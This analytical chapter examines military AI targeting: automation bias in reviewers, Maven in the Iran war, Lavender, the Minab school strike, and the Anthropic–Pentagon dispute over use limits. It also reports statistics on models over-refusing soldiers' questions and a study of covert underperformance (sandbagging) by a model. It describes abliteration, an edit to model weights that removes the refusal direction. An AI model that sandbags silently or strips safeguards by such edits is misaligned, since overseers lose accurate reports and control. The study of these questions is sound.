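Shadow testing relies on a person to approve every shot, and armed forces often rely on a similar check after they have cut testing short. The software proposes a target, and the person approving it has the last chance to catch a fault that the missing tests would have found. Less than two weeks into the Iran war, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, promised in writing that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026).

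The protection human review gives depends on how well the person checks. *Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, points out that operators are generally supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently, but they may become too willing to defer to the software.

### What a reviewer needs

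A real review requires four things. For the crew of the base's interceptor, they would be:

- *Time* to examine the evidence. Twelve seconds may be enough to check a position on a map, but not to study a video.
- *Independent information* from outside the system, such as the coded reply from a helicopter's transponder.
- *Authority to say no*. A gunner who expects punishment whenever a drone gets through will approve doubtful shots.
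- *Knowledge of when the system fails*. A crew that knows about the trouble with low sun can be more careful at sunset.

Adding reviewers does not make up for a lack of independent information. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the errors let 10 through. But if 50 of the errors come from an outdated database that the reviewers also use, they will probably catch none of those. They will catch 45 of the other 50, so 55 wrong targets will get through. A second team using the same database would catch most of the five other errors but miss the 50 that came from the database.

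ARI, an American AI policy advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would exclude defensive systems that must react at once, so it would probably not apply to the interceptor. Five seconds gives an operator enough time to stop an obviously wrong shot, but not to learn anything that isn't already on the screen.

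### Minutes and seconds per target

The Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir, puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select a target, compare the weapons that could reach it and order the strike. Staff previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

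*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in exercises, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting team with more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target.

The average review time per target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the time available, divided by the number of targets. Twenty reviewers have 72,000 seconds between them in an hour, so they can spend an average of 72 seconds on each of 1,000 targets. A staff of 2,000 could spend two person-hours on each target.

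The table applies the same calculation to other rates, assuming that 20 people are on duty day and night and do nothing but review. The Iran figures come from Kane and Chaudhry. The rate of 5,000 a day is the capacity Maven reached with language models, according to the journalist Katrina Manson (GZERO Media, 2026).

| Rate | Targets a day | One reviewer per target | Two reviewers per target |
|---|---|---|---|
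| Average over 38 days in Iran | 342 | 84 minutes | 42 minutes |
| First day in Iran | 1,000 | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Maven with language models | 5,000 | 5 min 46 s | 2 min 53 s |
| The Army's goal | 24,000 | 72 seconds | 36 seconds |

These are not estimates of how long anyone spent on a target in Iran. The real staff was certainly larger than 20, and analysts had prepared many of the targets long before the war. But reviewers also need time to eat, sleep and handle other duties, and targets arrive in bursts.

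Armed forces can speed up targeting without checking targets less carefully. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it, which is less than two minutes of analysis an hour. If software did all the collecting, an analyst could give about 33 targets an hour the same attention, or spend 20 minutes on each of three. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, which is true if commanders use some of the saved time for analysis. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, doubts that they do. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he says that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review them.

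### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to fire at a real missile in 1991. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a US battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an electronic query to identify the aircraft and got no valid reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry later found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The battery also lacked its communications equipment, so the crew could not compare their radar picture with anyone else's. Their training had emphasised reacting quickly to generic threats and taught them little about recognising false alarms.

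On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, an officer had ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, meaning to decide later whether to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its investigation in January 2005. It judged Patriot a substantial success against Iraq's ballistic missiles, nine of which the batteries had engaged. But it found that the identification equipment performed poorly, that batteries were badly connected to other sources of information, and that Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. Automatic operation suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had prepared for, but in Iraq the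 coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in a month, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

With so many friendly aircraft, even a very reliable classifier produces a worrying share of false alarms. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, the crews would have seen about four false alarms and nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the alarms would have been wrong. A crew that knew only that the software classified 99.99 per cent of aircraft correctly would have trusted its alarms far too much.

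The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. Kane and Chaudhry stress its finding that operators had no way to question the sensor data once the system's assumptions stopped holding. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but very little time, almost no independent information and little knowledge of how the software failed.

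### Experiments on automation bias

Laboratory experiments suggest that the Patriot crews' trust was not unusual. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 40 per cent of the problems it failed to point out, while those without it missed almost none. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

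Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a decision closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to decide from memory whether to fire a simulated drone missile. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. They could not look at the marked picture again. Deferring is reasonable when your own memory is shaky, but these participants had no good evidence that the robot was more reliable.

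Reviewers' experience with AI affects how much they rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short course that shows soldiers what a system can do might therefore make them worse reviewers than a longer one that also shows them its mistakes.

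These participants were members of the public and students, not soldiers. Professional training and responsibility for a death could make soldiers more careful, but exhaustion could make them less careful. The evidence from military users is scattered and mixed. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target. But during an exercise, soldiers in Probasco's study noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. Those soldiers had engineers nearby and were not under time pressure from an enemy.

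### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation of Lavender, a system Israel's army used in Gaza. The investigation's main sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's population and rated how likely each person was to be a militant. At one point it had flagged about 37,000 people.

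According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found that about 90 per cent were correct and then allowed wide use of the list. Some of the mistaken names belonged to police officers or rescue workers whose communication patterns resembled those of militants. Others belonged to people who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. The officers said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

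A 10 per cent error rate in a list of 37,000 people is about 3,700 errors. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds a name would take one person about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Twenty seconds is four times ARI's proposed minimum for each decision, but checking a target's sex cannot reveal that he is a rescue worker or bought a second-hand phone. The reviewers would have needed other evidence, such as his job or who was using the phone that week.

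The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. The military's rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

Both accounts could be partly true. An army can require an independent examination in its orders while officers under pressure reduce it to a glance. The public evidence cannot show how often this happened, because it consists of a few officers' recollections and an official description of the rules. Records of how long each review took and how many names reviewers rejected would be much better evidence. For example, if a tenth of the names were wrong and reviewers rejected only one name in a hundred, they would have missed at least nine-tenths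 of the errors.

### Maven in the Iran war

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, Cooper's headquarters, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise the targets, at more than twice the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After 38 days, the total had reached 13,000 strikes, according to Pentagon data.

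The latest public accuracy figures appear to be from before the war. In evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's figure dropped below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. The software has changed a great deal since then and may now be more accurate than the analysts.

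These figures do not mean that 40 per cent of the strikes in Iran hit the wrong thing, because recognising a truck in a picture is one step in choosing a target. Many targets were also fixed sites that analysts already knew about. Some errors could be missed trucks, which may waste an opportunity but do not cause a mistaken strike.

The test also didn't measure how accurate an analyst and Maven are together. An analyst would be right 60 per cent of the time by always accepting Maven's answer and 84 per cent of the time by always ignoring it. If the two made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right in about 94 per cent of cases (1 − 0.4 × 0.16), and an analyst who could always tell which answer to trust would reach that figure. The combination could therefore be anywhere from much worse than a person alone to noticeably better, depending mostly on the quality of the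 review. Their combined accuracy is the most useful number for a force that relies on review as its main safeguard, and nobody has published it.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. Iranian officials say the strike killed more than 175 children and teachers (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). An initial US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, but President Trump said in June that he did not think they were. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

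The school's building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard compound beside it. Most of the reporting traces the strike to old information about that building. Just Security describes a preliminary finding that the Defense Intelligence Agency's classification of the target was out of date. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's computer systems did not share data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a person familiar with the strike said somebody had identified the building as a factory.

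Accounts of the AI's role conflict. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary assessment that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also quotes officials who blamed "human error in wartime". *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who said the compound had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades. By August the public evidence pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a specific AI error. In November O'Connor wrote that media reports citing US officials had also blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

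The later reports do not necessarily contradict the earlier ones. Software can correctly pass on an old label, and people can trust the label more because it comes from an advanced system. But there is not enough public evidence to say how much that happened here. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had for months put off ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike.

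The available evidence suggests that reviewers lacked independent information more than time. Albergotti explains that people normally review such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older pictures would have had little reason to doubt the target. The school also appeared in public sources, including Iranian business listings. A five-minute internet search for each of 1,000 targets would have taken 20 people a little over four hours.

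The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and the building could not move, so Iran was not forcing them to strike it that day either. Planners may have wanted to hit the whole compound at once for surprise, but they could have left out any site that nobody had recently checked. The legal duty to take feasible precautions is stricter when there is time to take them.

The military also had fewer people to consult about risks to civilians. In 2025, Hegseth drastically reduced a Pentagon office that Congress had created to help prevent accidental attacks on civilians, the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported. Nobody has shown that the office would have found the school.

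### Would people do better alone?

People also make deadly targeting mistakes without AI. In 1991 US aircraft bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 civilians. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computerised combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but some of the crew, under great stress, reported that it was descending. The crew might not have fired if they had trusted the system more.

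AI might also catch some of the mistakes people make. Albergotti's sources think software could have found the school in Minab by comparing satellite images or reading public listings. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes systems that look for civilians passing through an area, or for the symbols on humanitarian sites, and can pause an attack, but it gives no figures for how well they work. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same error faster.

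A useful warning system would also have to be independent of the software that proposes targets. If both used the same outdated database, the warning system would also misidentify the school as a barracks. It could search public maps, recent images and lists of hospitals and schools. A person would have to explain in writing why any flagged target was lawful. Even if the system raised ten false warnings for each real one, reviewers could spend their limited time on the flagged targets.

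Better accuracy may still mean more mistakes in total. Suppose a force without AI makes 100 strikes a day and 4 per cent hit the wrong target. With AI, it makes 1,000 strikes a day and 2 per cent hit the wrong target. The error rate has halved, but mistaken strikes have risen from 4 to 20 a day. CSIS describes the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, so the error rate would have to fall by nine-tenths to keep the number of mistakes the same. Commanders could reply that more strikes end a war sooner. In Iran they had not ended the war by late November, although Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list.

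An experiment could show whether AI makes review better or worse. Testers would take several hundred past targets whose true nature is now known and add some traps, such as a school in a former barracks. They would randomly assign trained analysts to work with or without the software, and run the software alone on the same targets. Each group would work at a peacetime pace and then at a wartime one. The testers would count the wrong targets each group approved and the valid ones it rejected. Kane and Chaudhry have called for experiments that measure how closely operators check AI at the speed of real operations. During a war, an independent team could also investigate a random sample of strikes, including those nobody has complained about.

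The base commander can run a small version of this test in an afternoon. Airport security services already insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. With the interceptor's launcher disconnected, the commander could mix 20 recorded helicopter tracks, all labelled "drone", into a simulated raid and count how many the crew approve. If they approve 14, they are catching only about 30 per cent of the errors that matter most, and the helicopters' safety depends mainly on the no-fire corridor.

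## When the supplier or the model refuses

A commander can give orders to a crew that approves bad shots, but not to the company that makes the software. Even when an adversary has left a force no choice, the company or the model it has trained may refuse a use. In 2026 the US military and one of its main AI suppliers went to court over the supplier's limits on use.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

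In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin reconstructed the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon from emails, memoranda and sworn statements. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see the military's prompts nor enforce the terms by technical means. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security risk at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

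In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

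Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

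At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, and the department has since allowed other suppliers' models onto its classified networks.

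Congress had defined a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael gave the justification in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, after the public announcement, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received its formal notice the same day.

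None of the reasons Lin describes was an enemy action that made either forbidden use necessary. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that nothing else could fill the gap. US forces also reportedly used Claude in Iran while both limits were still in the contract. Based on the public evidence, the pressure on Anthropic came from the Pentagon's view of who should set the terms.

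### Two courts

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had designated the company under two laws. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts, and it has won in one and lost in the other.

In California, Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, without first giving the company a chance to respond. The evidence on sabotage favoured Anthropic, because an installed Claude model does not change and Anthropic cannot access it or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that it could not trust the company. Lin's March order still left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers (Lin, 2026).

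The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security and on 8 April declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. The war thus made the judges more reluctant to act as an outside check on the Pentagon.

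On 25 September the same court upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for seeing continued use of Claude as a national security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant it.

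As of early December 2026, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law. Lin ruled against the wider measures, such as the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal the ruling.

### Two rules in NSPM-11

Trump made general policy on the same question in NSPM-11, his June memorandum on AI in national security. It does not name Anthropic.

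One rule requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule makes sense for remote switches, because an enemy who broke into the company could use them too. Based on the evidence in Lin's court, the Pentagon's version of Claude already met the technical part of the rule.

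The rule's effect on contracts and training is less clear. A clause against autonomous warfare could count as a way to "prevent use", and so could refusals that a company trains into a model before delivery. The White House also requires systems to be "steerable", and defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. Agencies could read that as a demand for models whose refusals they can remove.

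A supplier that finds a dangerous fault in a wartime system would now need federal approval before changing it, which could also delay the repair. Such delays can be dangerous. At Dhahran, the corrected Patriot software arrived one day too late. The memorandum does not stop the supplier from warning users directly, and a warning is often more urgent than the repair. Agencies should decide in advance who can approve an emergency correction at night.

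The other rule requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end their contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. It also applies to subcontractors. The one-year exceptions can cover, for example, an operational need or testing, but the agency head must personally report each one.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this rule as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. The text does not specify how many incidents make a pattern. A company that twice insisted on a limit for safety reasons might lose all its national security work, so suppliers have a reason to keep quiet about their doubts.

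The exceptions suggest that the government found it hard to do without a supplier it said it could not trust. Breaking Defense mentions the National Security Agency (NSA) as a reported case of a pressing need that justifies an exception. Lin cited news reports that the NSA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, a month after the Pentagon labelled the company a risk.

### The government's argument

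The case against a supplier's limits has three premises:

1. Elected leaders, and officers who answer to them, decide how the country fights.
2. Forces in combat need supplies that no outsider can interrupt.
3. The law already limits what forces may do, and elected legislators can tighten it.

If these are true, a company should not add limits of its own.

Both sides accept that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", as Amodei wrote in February. But authority over an army does not include authority over everything that companies might sell to it. A truck maker that refuses to certify its axles above ten tonnes, for example, is not making a military decision.

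Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) makes a narrower argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of its product when missions depend on that vendor. This argument is more persuasive because an army can usually find another supplier before it signs a contract, but may not be able to in the middle of a battle.

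The government's best evidence for the second premise is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A crew with twelve seconds to stop a drone would not have time to call, and proof that Anthropic cannot switch Claude off does not answer that objection. Still, the biggest interruption of 2026 came from the government. The day before the war in Iran began, it ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, though the phase-out period spared the military the immediate effects.

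The third premise is the weakest for autonomous weapons. A weapon can be unreliable even when its use is lawful. The main American policy on such weapons is also a directive that the Pentagon writes and can change, so the Pentagon's promise to stay within the rules gives less assurance when it can rewrite some of them. The premise is stronger for surveillance, where the Constitution and acts of Congress also bind the Pentagon.

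### The supplier's argument

A supplier can reply with three premises of its own:

1. The maker knows the model's faults better than the buyer does.
2. The law lags behind what models can do.
3. The buyer tests too little to find the faults for itself.

It follows, on this view, that the maker should be able to rule out uses for which the model is not ready.

Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits on Claude reflected the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer sees far more of a model's failures than any one customer. But Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude or how it answered, so it may have known little about how well Claude did their work.

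The second premise is plausible for surveillance. A law that lets an analyst look up one person's public records may also let a model combine the records of 300 million people, which perhaps no legislature has considered. However, the proper remedy is a new law, and a company that sets its own limits in the meantime does not answer to voters. Those limits also protect nobody if the government can buy a similar model without them.

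The Pentagon's loss of testers and its reliance on vendors' benchmarks support the third premise, but Anthropic's own evidence slightly complicates it. To show that it could not have hidden a backdoor in Claude, the company pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers independently evaluate each new model. The premise and Anthropic's point can both be true, because tests for office work and network security may show very little about how a model would choose targets.

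These premises justify a duty to warn the buyer more clearly than they justify a veto. If a senior official reads the maker's evidence and still wants the system, the official can accept the risk in writing, as with any other hazard. The maker should then be free to decline. Amodei's offer to help replace Claude would have allowed that, and the Pentagon could have accepted the offer without punishing anyone.

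### Moral refusals and reliability refusals

A company may refuse because it thinks a use is wrong, or because it thinks the system will do the job badly. Better test results can answer only the second objection. If a trial showed that Claude chose targets more accurately than trained officers, a company worried only about reliability should allow the use, but one that thinks machines should never make such decisions would still refuse.

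Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare mostly because of reliability, and to mass surveillance mostly on moral and legal grounds, although it also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. It then blurred this distinction in court by saying that removing either limit would contradict its "deeply held values", which gives a buyer little reason to pay for a reliability trial.

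The distinction between reliability limits and moral limits matters most in an emergency. A reliability limit depends on how the model compares with the alternatives, so it can reasonably be relaxed when the alternatives get worse. The contract could let a named commander exceed such a limit under attack without calling the maker first, provided that the commander records the reason and reports any failures to the maker. A moral limit does not depend on that comparison in the same way, and a force that expects to need a forbidden use should find another supplier before an attack begins.

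The wording of a limit matters too. The base's interceptor fires automatically, but only at drones. If its software used a model supplied under a contract that forbade "lethal autonomous warfare", the commander would need to know in advance whether the ban covered shooting down a machine.

### How often models refuse military requests

A model can refuse even when its maker and its user agree on the job. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to correct this.

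In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested whether 31 public models would refuse questions that soldiers might ask. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 realistic, common questions that a commercial model might treat as unsafe. A program flagged replies containing phrases such as "I can't", and an AI model classified the flagged replies as refusals, evasions or admissions of ignorance.

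| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT 4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |

Most of the remaining replies were evasive or blank. A Chinese model answered most often, which is awkward for an American force that wants a cooperative assistant.

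These figures do not measure how often models refuse soldiers' requests in daily work, because the veterans deliberately picked questions that models were likely to refuse. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if commercial ones look unsuitable. Newer models have replaced many of those they tested.

Models refused far less often on *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military test set, where the highest refusal rate was 1.7 per cent, or nine questions. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7 per cent of the veterans' questions but scored 94.3 per cent for accuracy on *ARMOR 2025*, so the choice of questions explains most of the difference. The few refusals tended to come on questions with serious consequences, such as when soldiers may open fire or how they should treat detainees, so a low average refusal rate can still include refusals where an answer matters most.

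### The cost of removing refusals

EdgeRunner had already trained one of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b, for military work, but this did not reduce refusals. The original and the military version each answered only 3 per cent of the veterans' questions.

FitzGerald and colleagues then used abliteration to edit the military version without retraining it. They gave the model a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the numbers that passed through each layer. The difference between the averages for the two sets gave a direction, r, associated with refusing. They altered the matrices that add to the model's running calculation. A full edit replaces each matrix W with W − rrᵀW, where r has length 1, which stops the matrix from adding anything in that direction. An automated search tried different edit strengths in different layers.

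| Edit | Veterans' questions answered | Change in military test scores | Change in general test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | – | – |
| Moderate | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| Strong | 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| Stronger | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| Most extreme | 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

The moderate edit gains a lot for a small average drop in scores, but the drop varies widely between tests. At the 93.1 per cent level, scores fell by 4 per cent on a cyber test and by 24 per cent on a test about the C-130 transport aircraft. The researchers examined cases where the edited model failed and found that its reasoning was as long as before but wrong more often.

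Suppose a unit asks 1,000 ordinary questions, and the unedited model answers 800 correctly, refuses 20 and gets the rest wrong. If accuracy fell as in the table, the edit that lets the model answer 93.1 per cent of the veterans' questions would remove at most 20 refusals and add about 114 wrong answers. The moderate edit would add about 16 wrong answers. Removing refusals is therefore worthwhile mainly for work in which refusals are common or each one matters a great deal.

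FitzGerald and colleagues want developers to train military models from an earlier stage without the examples that teach refusal, while keeping other protections, such as those for personal information. That might avoid the loss of accuracy, but they did not test it. Their measure counts any reply without a refusal phrase as an answer, even if it is wrong, so a model that gave deliberately useless advice would score well.

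### Visible refusal and silent failure

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some tasks without saying so, where an open refusal would arguably have been right.

Suppose an engineer at the base asks a model to adjust the interceptor's tracking software after a raid. If the model refuses, the engineer knows at once that the work is not done and can spend three hours doing it by hand. If the model instead writes weak code that passes a quick check, the engineer has no reason to redo the work, and the base may discover the fault only when drones get through the following night.

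Even an open refusal can be as dangerous as a miss when a drone is twelve seconds away. Testers should look for refusals before a raid by running the unit's likely requests through the installed model, which stays the same until somebody replaces it. They should run each request several times, because the same model may answer it once and refuse it the next time.

A buyer who demands a model that never refuses should also check the quality of its answers. The buyer could give the model pairs of equally difficult tasks, one of a kind it used to refuse and one of a kind it always accepted. Worse work on the formerly refused tasks would be a sign that the model was still resisting them in a less visible way, or that the edit to remove refusals had damaged it.

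The crew should receive a list of the requests that failed these tests, along with any uses the contract forbids. When the model refuses in service, it should give a reason the crew can act on. If it lacks information, someone can supply it. If it may not be able to do part of the job, a person can take over that part. If a rule forbids the request, the crew needs to know who can change the rule, so that they don't spend the raid rewording the request.

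The commander also needs another way to do the work that is already installed and approved. A second model helps only if it refuses different requests from the first, and a model built on the same original may refuse the same ones, as EdgeRunner's military version of gpt-oss-20b showed. For the interceptor, the fallback might be the old guns, if the base has kept them and their gunners are still in practice.

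## Network defenders: when attackers use AI first

The hospital that could safely postpone its tumour tool never chose to take part in a conflict, but criminals can attack its computer network at any time. They may want to sell patients' records or demand a ransom for unlocking files, and many now use AI agents. If the computers fail, staff can fall back on paper and telephones, as the base could fall back on its old guns, but they will work more slowly and make more mistakes. The managers are therefore considering the AI tool that disconnects infected machines without human approval.

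### Many attempts against one mistake

An attacker can fail hundreds of times and still try again. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) cites a calculation by Sven Krasser, chief scientist of the security company CrowdStrike. If a detection system catches 99 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The chance reaches 50 per cent after 69 attempts.

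AI agents reduce the effort each attempted attack takes. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems, quoted in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026), argues that skilled attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because such attackers were few. Agents can search anyone's forgotten websites and old code, so obscurity no longer protects an organisation.

Krasser's calculation assumes that the defender does nothing about the attempts it catches. If the hospital locks an attacker out after ten caught attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 10 per cent. Attackers can return under a new identity, so the real benefit is smaller, but the defender can still treat repeated failures as a warning.

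The defender's mistakes do far more harm than the attacker's. Suppose the hospital has 5,000 machines and the tool wrongly disconnects any given machine once in 100,000 days. That makes about 18 mistakes a year, probably more than the number of real break-ins. Disconnecting a clerk's laptop for ten minutes is a nuisance, but disconnecting the server that carries readings from intensive care could kill a patient. A bank that wrongly shuts down its payment system may leave thousands of people unable to buy food or fuel. Attackers who learn what triggers the tool could also set it off deliberately to disconnect the hospital's machines.

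### Hoffman's warning about fragile defences

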